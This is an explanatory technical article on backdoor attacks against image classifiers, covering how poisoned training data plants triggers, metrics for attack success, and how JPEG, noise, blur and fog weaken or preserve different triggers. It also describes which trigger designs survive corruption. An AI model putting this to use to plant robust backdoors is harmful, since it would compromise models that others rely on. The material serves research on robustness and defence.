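# Backdoor attacks on image models under noise, fog, JPEG compression and other distribution shift

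## Backdoors, image corruptions and the measurement of attack success

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model so that the model gives an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a trigger, and acts normally otherwise. An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In a backdoored classifier, the trigger is a pattern or a change to the picture, and the chosen output is usually one fixed class, called the target class. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2017, mostly on the uncorrupted images of standard benchmarks. Pictures from cameras in everyday use can be grainy, foggy, blurred by motion, or compressed by a phone or website. Whether a backdoor still works on such pictures depends on the trigger and the model. Published results also depend on which images the experimenters corrupted and what they counted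 as success.

### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

Attackers usually insert a backdoor through the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) picked training images at random, added copies with a trigger and a label of their choosing, and then trained the network more or less as usual.

A small example shows the mechanism. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, dog and truck. An attacker takes 5,000 images from classes other than airplane, paints a 3×3 white square in the lower right corner of each, and relabels them all "airplane". The poisoning rate, meaning the share of training images that carry the trigger, is 10%. The square covers 9 of 1,024 pixels. Whoever trains on this set minimises the ordinary training loss, which now contains two sums:

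$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ measures how far its answer lies from the label, $y$ is the true class, $T$ adds the trigger and $t$ is the target class. The poisoned images show dogs, ships and trucks, and almost the only thing that distinguishes them from the rest is the white square, so detecting the square is an easy way to reduce the poisoned sum. The clean sum keeps the network accurate on everything else, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary images notices nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues examined a network for handwritten digits and found filters in its first layer that had specialised in detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign network, only a few groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer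 that became active when the trigger was present.

Experiments on corruption often poison 10% of the training data so that the attack is strong to begin with, but an attack can succeed with far less. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed only about 50 poisoned images in a face dataset of around 600,000.

The trigger need not be a square. The main kinds are these:

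- A patch overwrites a small fixed block of pixels. This is the BadNets attack.
- A blended pattern covers the whole image faintly. Chen and colleagues compute $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $k$ is the pattern, $x$ the image and $\alpha$ the blend ratio.
- A warp adds nothing and moves the existing pixels slightly. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, apply the same small, smooth field of displacements to every image.
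- An image-specific faint pattern comes from a steganographic encoder, a network that hides messages in pictures. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, hide a short string this way, and the resulting perturbation differs from image to image. Their attack goes by the name ISSBA.
- A rotation turns the object by a set angle. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Just Rotate it*, used angles from 15° to 90°.
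- A colour shift changes the hue or colour balance of the whole image. It follows the same logic as rotation, and Wu and colleagues note that other image transformations could in principle serve as triggers.

The CIFAR-10 example is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker changes the labels. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a dog labelled "airplane" looks wrong to anyone who checks. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves the labels unchanged. But a network can recognise an airplane without the white square, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the square. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) addresses this by first perturbing the airplanes to make them harder to classify, though a person would still call them airplanes.

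Clean-label attacks need a higher poisoning rate than dirty-label attacks and still succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). The size of the target class also limits how much of the training set a clean-label attacker can poison. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so an attacker targeting the airplane class who poisons 10% of the set has altered every airplane image. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only against dirty-label attacks.

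### The corruption benchmarks

"Noisy" and "foggy" need a fixed meaning before anyone can compare results, and the field takes it from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote algorithms for 15 common corruptions, degradations that no adversary has tailored to the model, and sorted them into four families:

| Family | Corruptions |
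| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 types comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. ImageNet-C applies them to the validation images of ImageNet, a large photographic dataset, and CIFAR-10-C is its small-image counterpart. The benchmark also provides one extra type per family, so some later work, such as *SwordBench* (2026), counts 19 types.

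Severity levels are not comparable across corruption types, so a backdoor that withstands severity 3 has withstood different amounts of damage depending on the corruption. Fog at a given level often hides an object more than a brightness change does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of an older network, AlexNet, before averaging. In the *SwordBench* tests of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, Gaussian noise visibly hurt accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise only from severity 4.

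The ImageNet-C images are also saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image in the Gaussian-noise folder was compressed after the noise was added. This compression may noticeably affect a faint trigger.

The benchmark's preprint, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reported that results on corrupted 32×32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. Over 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32, or on MNIST, a set of even smaller images of handwritten digits. The preprint's finding concerns ordinary accuracy rather than backdoors, but it is a reason to be careful about applying CIFAR-10 results to full-size photographs.

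Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the benchmark for testing and discouraged training on its corruptions. An experimenter who fine-tunes a trained model (trains it further) on CIFAR-10-C can still learn something about backdoors, but the model's accuracy on those corruptions no longer measures how it copes with unfamiliar ones.

### Three rates

Write $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Let $N$ be the number of test images and $M$ the number whose true class is not the target. Then

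$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t} \mathbb{1}\big[f(T(x_i))=t\big]$$

$$\text{no-trigger target rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=t\big]$$

ASR stands for attack success rate. "Clean" in clean accuracy means that the images have no trigger, though they may still be corrupted. To measure any of the three metrics under a corruption $c$, the experimenter replaces each original image with its corrupted version.

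The restriction $y_i \neq t$ is easy to forget. If the target class is airplane and the airplanes, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, are included, an accurate model that ignores the trigger will still have an ASR of about 10%.

Few people measure the no-trigger target rate on clean, sharp images, since an accurate model rarely labels a dog "airplane". Under corruption, ignoring this rate can make a backdoor look more effective than it is. Suppose heavy fog makes a model label 40% of all non-airplanes "airplane", perhaps because a pale grey frame looks like sky. An ASR of 45% on foggy images would then suggest that the backdoor works almost half the time, even though the trigger added only a net five percentage points.

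The control matters just as much when the ASR is already high and rises slightly. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), increasing Gaussian noise cut clean accuracy from 90.9% to 44.6%, while the ASR of a clean-label attack rose from 98.7% to 99.6%. The noise may have strengthened the trigger, or it may have moved a few more images into the target class through general misclassification. The two published rates are not enough to tell which happened.

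Corruption can also set off the backdoor by itself. One trigger that Gu and colleagues used was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit image. They ruled out false alarms by checking that this corner was always dark in ordinary images, but impulse noise turns random pixels bright or dark, so it could produce the trigger by chance. WaNet has a similar weakness because its trigger is an elastic warp, and elastic transformation is one of the 15 benchmark corruptions. Nguyen and Tran trained their network to classify images correctly under other, random warps, which should limit the problem, though these warps differ from the benchmark's.

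Early papers included similar controls. Chen and colleagues measured an "attack success rate with a wrong key", for instance with a different pair of glasses from the trigger pair, and got 0%, but they added no corruption to their images. Another check is to show triggered images to a model without a backdoor, since a sticker is itself a mild corruption. Gu and colleagues did this with a yellow square on traffic signs, and average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%.

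Work on corrupted images often omits such controls. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for accuracy and ASR at every combination of corruption and severity, but neither formula counts the images without a trigger that the model assigns to the target class.

### Where corruption enters

An experimenter can introduce corruption at four places, and "survives corruption" means something different at each of them.

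| Place | What the network receives | Typical situation | What survival means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test image, after the trigger | $c(T(x))$ | A camera photographs a stickered sign in fog | The damaged trigger still resembles the trained one closely enough to work |
| Test image, before the trigger | $T(c(x))$ | An attacker stamps a patch on a foggy photograph and uploads the file | An intact trigger still outweighs what is left of the picture |
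| Poisoned training set | $c(T(x))$ or $T(c(x))$ with label $t$, during training | A data pipeline compresses every image it collects | The network can still learn the trigger |
| Later fine-tuning data | $c(x)$ with label $y$, usually without triggers | An owner adapts a finished model to night-time images | The link from trigger to target class stays in the weights |

For a patch trigger, the order of trigger and corruption determines whether the corruption affects the trigger. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The lens, sensor and file compression acted on the note and the sign alike, so the corruption came after the trigger, $c(T(x))$. The triggers in the training images were digital squares, scaled to the sign but not tilted with it, yet the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The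 result comes from a single photograph, but it tests the order that applies in a physical attack.

In what Wu and colleagues call the digital setting, an attacker sends an image file straight to the classifier. The attacker can add the square to a photograph that is already foggy, so its pixels have exactly the values they had in training, however thick the fog. If the receiving website recompresses the upload, the square is compressed too, but the fog still doesn't affect it. In their physical test, Nguyen and Tran warped images digitally, displayed them on a screen and photographed the screen, so the camera degraded a trigger made in software.

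The order matters much less for a blended trigger. Adding noise $n$ after blending gives $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x + n$, while adding it before gives $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)(x+n)$. Ignoring the clipping of pixel values at black and white, the two images differ only by $\alpha n$, which is a fifth of the noise when $\alpha$ is 0.2. ISSBA's encoder takes the image as input, so if the photograph is corrupted first, the encoder computes a new pattern for the corrupted version.

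The benchmarks make experiments more likely to use the order that favours a patch. ImageNet-C consists of images that are already corrupted, so a researcher who downloads it and stamps a trigger on top measures $T(c(x))$, probably without having chosen to. To measure $c(T(x))$, the order in the formulas of Liu and colleagues, she has to run the corruption code herself on triggered images.

When training images are corrupted, it matters which ones. If a pipeline compresses every image, compression carries no information about the label. If only the poisoned images are JPEG-compressed, compression artefacts predict the target class as well as the patch does, and the network may learn the artefacts as part of the trigger. Nguyen and Tran encountered a similar problem when their networks at first learned pixel-level traces of the warping operation instead of the warp.

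Readers most easily confuse corruption during fine-tuning with corruption at other stages, because the corrupted images and the triggered images can be entirely different sets. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024), for example, fine-tunes backdoored models on CIFAR-10-C and on the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet. If the triggered test images are free of corruption, a high ASR shows that the backdoor survived the extra training, but not whether the trigger would work in fog.

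## What noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression do to a trigger

When a corruption comes after the trigger, it alters the trigger along with the picture. To work out what remains, treat the trigger as a signal added to the image,

$$\delta = T(x) - x,$$

and compare a triggered image with an untriggered one after both have gone through the same corruption:

$$\delta_c = c(T(x)) - c(x).$$

If $\delta_c$ is close to zero, the network has little of the trigger left to detect. Both images must receive the same random noise or fog pattern, otherwise $\delta_c$ would also include differences in the corruption.

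How much of the trigger remains depends on the size of $\delta$ and on how finely it varies across the image. A checkerboard that alternates between light and dark at every pixel has the highest spatial frequency an image can hold, and a tint over the whole picture has the lowest. The examples below are illustrations on artificial images, not measurements. Their pixel values are either grey levels from 0 to 255 or on a scale from 0 to 1.

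### JPEG compression

JPEG makes files smaller by discarding detail that people barely see. The standard, which the ITU (International Telecommunication Union) published in 1992, divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels. Software usually converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels first. Each block of each channel then goes through four steps:

1. The encoder subtracts 128 from every value, so that mid-grey becomes 0.
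2. A cosine transform rewrites the 64 pixel values $s_{ji}$ as 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern:

$$S_{vu}=\tfrac14\,C_uC_v\sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7}s_{ji}\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16}$$

   with $C_0=1/\sqrt2$ and $C_u=1$ for all other $u$. The coefficient $S_{00}$ holds the block's average brightness and $S_{77}$ its finest pattern.

3. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a quantisation table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
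4. The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the same step sizes, reverses the transform, adds 128 and clips the values to the range from 0 to 255.

Nearly all the loss in JPEG compression comes from rounding. ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), an annex to the JPEG standard, gives a sample table for brightness in which the rounding step is 16 for the lowest-frequency coefficient and 99 for the highest. Widely used JPEG software applies this table unchanged at quality 50 and scales it for other settings.

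Take a flat block of mid-grey at quality 50. An attacker adds a checkerboard whose pixels lie alternately 4 levels above and 4 levels below the grey. The highest coefficient becomes

$$S_{77}=\tfrac14\times4\times(5.13)^2\approx26,$$

and 26/99 is 0.27, which rounds to zero. The checkerboard also puts smaller amounts into fifteen other coefficients, but each is less than half its step and rounds to zero too. The decoder returns plain grey, and the trigger is gone.

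Now suppose the attacker adds 4 levels to every pixel, which changes each pixel by the same amount as the previous trigger did. Unlike that trigger, this one survives compression, because the lowest-frequency coefficient changes by 8 × 4 = 32, exactly two steps of 16, and the decoder returns a block that is 4 levels brighter.

Rounding can also strengthen a trigger. If the checkerboard's amplitude is 8 levels, $S_{77}$ is about 53, just over half of 99, so it rounds up to a full step. The decoded pattern then swings by about 24 levels in the middle of the block and by only 1 at its corners. In real photographs of grass or fabric, some coefficients already lie near a rounding boundary, so even a small addition can change how they round. But most photographs contain little energy at the highest frequencies, so the flat block is a fair approximation for much of the image.

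A BadNets square survives JPEG compression better. A 3×3 white square in the corner of a 32×32 mid-grey image lies inside a single JPEG block. It changes the block's lowest-frequency coefficient by about 143, or nine quantization steps, and the highest-frequency one by 7, which rounds to zero. After decoding, the square has softer edges but is still clearly visible.

The quality settings behind the benchmark's severities appear in the code of YAMLE, a machine-learning library whose developers adapted the original corruption functions. The step sizes in this table follow from the usual scaling rule, which caps them at 255:

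| Severity | Quality, CIFAR-10-C | Lowest and highest step | Quality, ImageNet-C | Lowest and highest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 6 and 40 | 25 | 32 and 198 |
| 2 | 65 | 11 and 69 | 18 | 44 and 255 |
| 3 | 58 | 13 and 83 | 15 | 53 and 255 |
| 4 | 50 | 16 and 99 | 10 | 80 and 255 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 and 124 | 7 | 114 and 255 |

The mildest JPEG corruption in ImageNet-C is thus coarser than the strongest in CIFAR-10-C. On the flat grey block, the 4-level checkerboard survives severity 1 of CIFAR-10-C, because its coefficient of 26 is more than half the quantization step of 40, but it disappears from severity 2 onwards. Even the uniform shift is rounded away at severity 4 of ImageNet-C, where its coefficient of 32 is less than half the step of 80. But in a photograph with blocks of many different brightnesses, the shift would push roughly 40% of the blocks over a rounding boundary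 and change each of those by 10 levels. The average shift would stay near 4 levels, but it would be unevenly spread across the blocks.

JPEG removes more from fine coloured patterns than from fine grey ones. At the fifth horizontal frequency, the quantisation step is 99 in the sample table for the colour channels and 24 in the one for brightness. Encoders also commonly store colour at reduced resolution.

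JPEG compression is a problem for an attacker who wants an invisible trigger. The ISO/IEC annex bases its tables on thresholds of human vision, so JPEG rounds most coarsely where people notice least, which is also the natural place to hide a trigger. Li, Chen and Chen (2026) report in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* that many invisible triggers depend on subtle high-frequency components, and that removing those components from triggered test images lowered the ASR significantly. They consider clean-label attacks especially vulnerable because these attacks often use tiny, high-frequency perturbations as triggers.

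In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues use a trigger that adds the same colour shift to every pixel, so people see a natural-looking picture in slightly different colours. Because the shift has no fine detail, JPEG has little to remove. Jiang and colleagues note that a network has difficulty learning a small shift, and they use a search algorithm to find one that is effective but still looks natural.

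### Noise

For Gaussian noise, the benchmark adds an independent random number to each colour value of each pixel:

$$c(x)=\text{clip}(x+n),\qquad n_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ rises from 0.04 to 0.10 in CIFAR-10-C and from 0.08 to 0.38 in ImageNet-C. Except where pixel values are clipped at black or white, the noise leaves the trigger $\delta$ unchanged and only makes it harder to distinguish from random variation.

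Signal-detection theory gives the best possible performance. Suppose a detector knows the original picture $x$ and the trigger $\delta$, and receives an image $z$ that may or may not contain the trigger. It subtracts $x$, multiplies each remaining value by the trigger's value at the same place, and adds up the products:

$$s=\sum_i\delta_i\,(z_i-x_i)$$

With the trigger present, $s$ averages $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Without it, $s$ averages zero. The noise makes $s$ fluctuate with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\delta\rVert$ in both cases, so the separation, measured in standard deviations, is

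$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sigma\lVert\delta\rVert}=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}.$$

In noise, a trigger's detectability depends only on its total energy. The 4-level checkerboard and the 4-level shift have the same norm, so they are equally easy to detect, even though JPEG compression affects them very differently.

As an illustration, compare a visible patch with a faint pattern at $\sigma=0.1$, the strongest level in CIFAR-10-C:

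- A 3×3 patch that changes all three colour channels by 0.5 alters 27 values. Its norm is $0.5\sqrt{27}\approx2.6$ and the separation is 26.
- A pattern of amplitude 0.02 over a whole 32×32 image alters 3,072 values. Its norm is $0.02\sqrt{3072}\approx1.1$ and the separation is 11.

A change of 0.02 is about 5 grey levels, a fifth of the noise in any single value. With a separation of 11, the ideal detector still makes an error on fewer than one in ten million images. Blended triggers are often stronger than this pattern. With a blend ratio of 0.2, a pixel that differs from the trigger by 0.3 changes by 0.06, and an average change of that size over the whole image would give a norm of about 3.3, larger than the patch's.

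Image size can reverse the ranking. On a 224×224 photograph, the norm of the 0.02 pattern rises to 7.8 because it covers 49 times as many pixels, while the norm of a 3×3 patch stays at 2.6. If the attacker enlarges the patch in proportion to the image, to 21×21 pixels, its norm becomes 18, again the larger of the two. Anyone comparing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results therefore needs to know whether the patch was enlarged with the image.

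A detector usually doesn't have the original picture, so the picture itself is a second source of noise. Photographs vary widely in average brightness, and a detector can't attribute a 4-level brightening to a trigger without knowing how bright the scene was. A fine checkerboard stands out better because smooth skies and walls contain nothing like it. High frequencies therefore help an attacker make a trigger that the detector can pick out, as well as one that is easier to conceal, but JPEG and blur remove them.

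The other noise corruptions affect light and dark triggers differently. Shot noise has a variance proportional to brightness, so it damages a white square more than a black one. At severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, its standard deviation is 0.14 on a white pixel and zero on a black one. At the same severity, impulse noise replaces a random 7% of the colour values with full black or full white. On average, it would turn about one of the 27 values in a white 3×3 square black. It would also produce Gu and colleagues' single-pixel trigger by chance in about 3.5% of greyscale images.

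*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C's noise images are lightly JPEG-compressed, whereas CIFAR-10-C comes as uncompressed arrays.

### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Averaging is a linear operation, so $\delta_c$ is simply the blurred trigger, whatever the picture underneath. At severity 5 on 32×32 images, the benchmark's defocus blur works out as a plain average over 3×3 pixels. For stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels, averaging over three pixels multiplies the contrast by

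$$\frac{1+2\cos(2\pi/p)}{3}.$$

Stripes 16 pixels apart keep 95% of their contrast, and stripes 8 pixels apart keep 80%. At $p=3$ the factor is zero, so the stripes vanish. At $p=2$ it is −1/3, so the stripes keep a third of their contrast but light and dark swap.

The checkerboard of ±4 levels varies in both directions, and the 3×3 average cuts it to ±0.44. On a flat background, rounding to whole grey levels removes what remains. At severity 4, the kernel averages a pixel with its four direct neighbours, which all have the opposite sign in a checkerboard, so the result is (1 − 4)/5, or −60%, of the original amplitude. The minus sign means that dark and light are reversed, and a network that learned the original pattern may not respond to its negative.

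None of these blurs changes a uniform shift. Under the severity-5 averaging blur, a 3×3 square away from the image border spreads over 5×5 pixels. The centre of the square keeps full contrast, but the square's norm falls by about 30%, from 2.6 to 1.8. The same blur reduces a single-pixel trigger to a ninth of its brightness.

Defocus blur weakens small patches much more in large images than in small ones. At severity 5, ImageNet-C averages over a disc with a radius of 10 pixels, which covers 317 pixels. This turns a 3×3 square with a contrast of 0.5 into a wide spot with a contrast of about 0.014, less than 4 grey levels. The centre of a patch 50 pixels across would be unchanged. Motion blur averages along a line at a random angle for each image, so it mostly removes narrow stripes that run across the line but preserves stripes parallel to it.

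WaNet's trigger needs separate treatment, because the warp adds no fixed pattern. If $d(p)$ is the small displacement at position $p$, then

$$x(p+d(p))-x(p)\approx d(p)\cdot\nabla x(p),$$

where $\nabla x$ is the rate at which brightness changes from pixel to pixel. On a flat grey block the warp changes nothing at all. Its signal lies along edges and textures, so blur weakens it by softening them. The displacement field itself is smooth, and larger outlines remain shifted after the blur, which should preserve part of the trigger.

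### Fog

In the benchmark's code, fog has two effects. Let $m$ be the brightest value in the picture, $a$ the strength of the fog, and $h$ a randomly generated haze map with values from 0 to 1. Then

$$c(x)=\frac{m}{m+a}\,(x+a\,h).$$

The formula adds haze and then rescales the result so that it is no brighter than the original maximum. If the trigger leaves $m$ unchanged, the haze cancels from the difference and

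$$\delta_c=\frac{m}{m+a}\,\delta.$$

Fog preserves the shape of every trigger but lowers its contrast. In a picture that contains pure white, CIFAR-10-C fog multiplies the contrast by 0.83 at severity 1 and by 0.40 at severity 5. ImageNet-C fog multiplies it by 0.40 at severity 1 and by 0.25 at severity 5, so the mildest setting for large images again matches the strongest for small ones. At a factor of 0.40, the pattern with amplitude 0.02 shrinks from about 5 grey levels to 2.

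The haze can hide a trigger from a detector that isn't given the haze pattern. At severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, it can add up to 0.6 to a pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, nearly forty times the 4-level shift. Because the haze varies mostly over broad areas, it hides a uniform brightening far more effectively than it hides a checkerboard, while JPEG and blur have the opposite effect. The haze also hides fine patterns to some extent, especially at higher severity, where it is rougher. The code builds the haze from coarse to fine, dividing the random variation at each finer scale by 3 at severity 1 but by only 1.75 at severity 5.

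The code adds the same amount of haze to red, green and blue, so the grey result doesn't imitate a trigger that raises red and lowers blue, though it does reduce that trigger's contrast. Another colour shift should hurt a colour trigger most. Jiang and colleagues tried a random colour shift as a defence and found it effective only when it went in the opposite direction to the trigger and cancelled it.

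A white square on a dim photograph also raises $m$, so the rescaling brightens the entire foggy image. If the brightest original value is 0.7 and $a$ is 1.5, the square raises the scaling factor from 0.32 to 0.40, making everything about a quarter brighter. This side effect arises when an experiment applies fog after the patch, and real fog would not produce it. The benchmark also ignores distance, whereas real fog hides a distant sign more than a near one.

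Like fog, the contrast corruption reduces the differences between pixels, but it adds no haze. It pulls each pixel value towards the average of its colour channel, leaving 15% of the original contrast at severity 5 in CIFAR-10-C and 5% in ImageNet-C. A trigger pattern weakens by the same proportion, but a uniform colour shift keeps its full strength because it moves the average itself.

### Signal strength and the network's response

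A trained network may detect a corrupted trigger far less reliably than an ideal detector could. Training on uncorrupted triggered images reinforces any feature that separates them from the other images, even one that slight blur would destroy. If a trigger pattern has both coarse and fine components, the network may rely only on the fine ones.

It may also fail to combine evidence across the image. In the noise example, a 3×3 filter gives a separation of 26 for the patch but only about 1 for the faint pattern. The pattern reaches its full separation of 11 only if later layers add up weak responses from the whole image with the right weights. A faint global trigger can therefore lose more separation than a compact trigger when the detector is imperfect.

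Which frequencies a network uses depends on its training. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that adding Gaussian noise to training images made networks less accurate under severe fog and contrast changes, although it improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C overall. A backdoored network trained that way might respond to coarser parts of the trigger. In *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network so that its last layers produced similar features for triggered images and their compressed versions. They chose the last layers because earlier ones are more sensitive to high frequencies. They report an ASR above 97% on compressed images, compared with less than 10% for ordinary backdoors.

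The signal account can also be wrong in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues found that JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the success of a BadNets attack by more than half, even though a high-contrast square should lose little to moderate compression. A network can evidently be more sensitive to small changes in its trigger than the signal loss suggests. It also chooses between classes by comparing scores, so a weakened trigger can still succeed if the corruption has weakened the evidence for the true class even more.

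### Predictions

The table shows what should happen to the trigger signal when a strong corruption is applied after the trigger. The entries assume the network uses whatever signal is left, and the ISSBA row also assumes that ISSBA's faint patterns are mostly high-frequency. Fog best distinguishes the frequency explanation from the simpler idea that faint triggers are fragile, because fine patterns should survive fog better than broad changes in brightness do.

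| Trigger | JPEG | Gaussian noise | Blur | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small high-contrast patch (BadNets) | Survives with softer edges | Survives | Survives on 32×32 images; nearly vanishes on large ones unless the patch is large too | Survives with less contrast |
| Blended pattern, fine detail | Mostly vanishes | Weakens; does better on larger images | Vanishes or reverses | Weakens but stays distinct from the haze |
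| Blended pattern, broad shapes | Survives | Weakens; does better on larger images | Survives | Weakens, and the haze can mask it |
| Smooth warp (WaNet) | Weakens along fine edges | Weakens, most of all in flat scenes | Weakens as edges soften | Weakens with the picture's contrast |
| Faint image-specific pattern (ISSBA) | Mostly vanishes | Weakens | Mostly vanishes | Weakens but stays distinct from the haze |
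| Uniform colour shift | Survives | Survives | Survives unchanged | Haze masks a change in brightness; a change in hue weakens |
| Rotation | Survives while the object is recognisable | Same | Same | Same |

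## Attack success when only the test images are corrupted

The most direct way to check these predictions is to corrupt only the triggered images given to a finished backdoored model, without changing its weights. The experiments below all do this, and they all apply the corruption after the trigger. Most of them test two or three corruptions on one kind of trigger. Liu and colleagues ran the widest test, using all 15 benchmark corruptions at all five severities.

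### Objects worn on the face

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday triggers: sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers, white tape, two temporary face tattoos and clip-on earrings. They gave photographs containing one of these triggers the label of a chosen target person, mixed them with ordinary portraits and used them to fine-tune the last two layers of a face-recognition network. When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, six of the seven triggers reached an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 98% on uncorrupted photographs in VGG16, a standard convolutional network, but the earrings reached only 69%.

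The team then degraded the test photographs in three ways that a camera or phone might: Gaussian blur with a kernel up to 40 pixels wide, increasingly heavy JPEG compression, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 60. On the usual 0-to-255 scale, 60 is equivalent to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, well inside ImageNet-C's range. They left the earrings out of these tests. For the bandana and the sunglasses, the two largest objects, the ASR stayed high even when the network had become visibly worse at recognising ordinary faces. For some of the smaller objects, ASR and accuracy both fell as image quality worsened.

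The pixel calculations predict roughly this pattern. Suppose a pair of sunglasses darkens an area of 80×25 pixels by 0.3 in a 224×224 photograph. At a noise level of 0.24, an ideal detector would separate images with and without the sunglasses by almost 100 standard deviations, compared with about 13 for a 6×6 dot of the same contrast, so noise should hide neither. Blur weakens the dot much more than the sunglasses, because the dot spreads into the surrounding skin while the middle of a dark lens stays dark.

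The high ASR is harder to interpret where accuracy has dropped a lot. Wenger and colleagues plot accuracy and ASR but not the no-trigger target rate, so the models may have classified some blurred faces as the target person even without sunglasses. They did find that, even without corruption, when the earring models misclassified a face without earrings, they tended to label it as the target person. Those models had learned their trigger unusually badly, so the problem may be much smaller for sunglasses. The reported ASR also appears to count photographs of the target person as successes, since models without a backdoor scored 10% with ten people in the dataset.

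The earrings also show how little the size of the pixel change can matter. Digitally moving them to the middle of the face and retraining the network raised the ASR from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck lowered their ASR from 99% to 81%. Face-recognition networks rely mostly on the face and give little weight to the edges of the picture, so a trigger near the edges is weak even before the image is corrupted.

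Large, coarse triggers have a disadvantage for the attacker, because similar objects can also activate the backdoor. The team photographed volunteers in 26 other accessories, and more than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, with headbands and hats among the most likely to do so. The accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor 20% of the time on average. That rate rose above 50% when the researchers removed three people who wore ordinary glasses from the training data, presumably because the network was no longer trained to distinguish sunglasses from other things on a face. These photographs were uncorrupted. Blur would make a hat and a bandana harder to tell apart, so false activations would probably become more common.

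A smaller experiment tested a natural change of conditions instead of simulated damage. The researchers filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new location with a different phone and took still images of their faces from the video. The ASR was 95%, close to the 98% on the original photographs.

### Rotated stop signs

Wu and colleagues followed the same procedure with rotation as the trigger. They added rotated stop signs labelled as 20 km/h speed limits to GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The poisoning rate was 0.05%, or about 20 of some 39,000 training images. They made the training rotations in software, but for testing they turned a real stop sign outdoors to each angle and took 30 photographs per angle. Without added corruption, the attack success rate on these photographs was 52% for a 15° trigger, 88% for 30°, 94% for 45° and 88% for 90°.

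JPEG compression down to quality 10 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.3 lowered the ASR by at most 10%. Both are severe by the standards of ImageNet-C, where quality 10 is the fourth of five JPEG severities and noise of 0.3 falls between the fourth and fifth levels. The result agrees with the prediction that a rotation trigger should still work as long as the object is recognisable. However, with 30 photographs per angle, a fall of ten percentage points is only three photographs.

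Blur reduced the attack success rate (ASR) more, by about 30% as the kernel grew from 1 to 10 pixels. The ASR then stayed roughly constant up to a kernel of 43 pixels. It fell less for larger trigger angles than for smaller ones.

The shape of a stop sign may explain the loss. A regular octagon looks the same after a turn of 45° or 90°, so at those angles only the lettering shows the rotation. Blur merges the white letters into a pale band. A vertical or diagonal band still looks different from a horizontal one, but a tilt of 15° is hard to see. If this is right, rotation is less robust to blur than the prediction table suggested, because blur can hide a stop sign's angle while the sign is still recognisable by its colour and outline.

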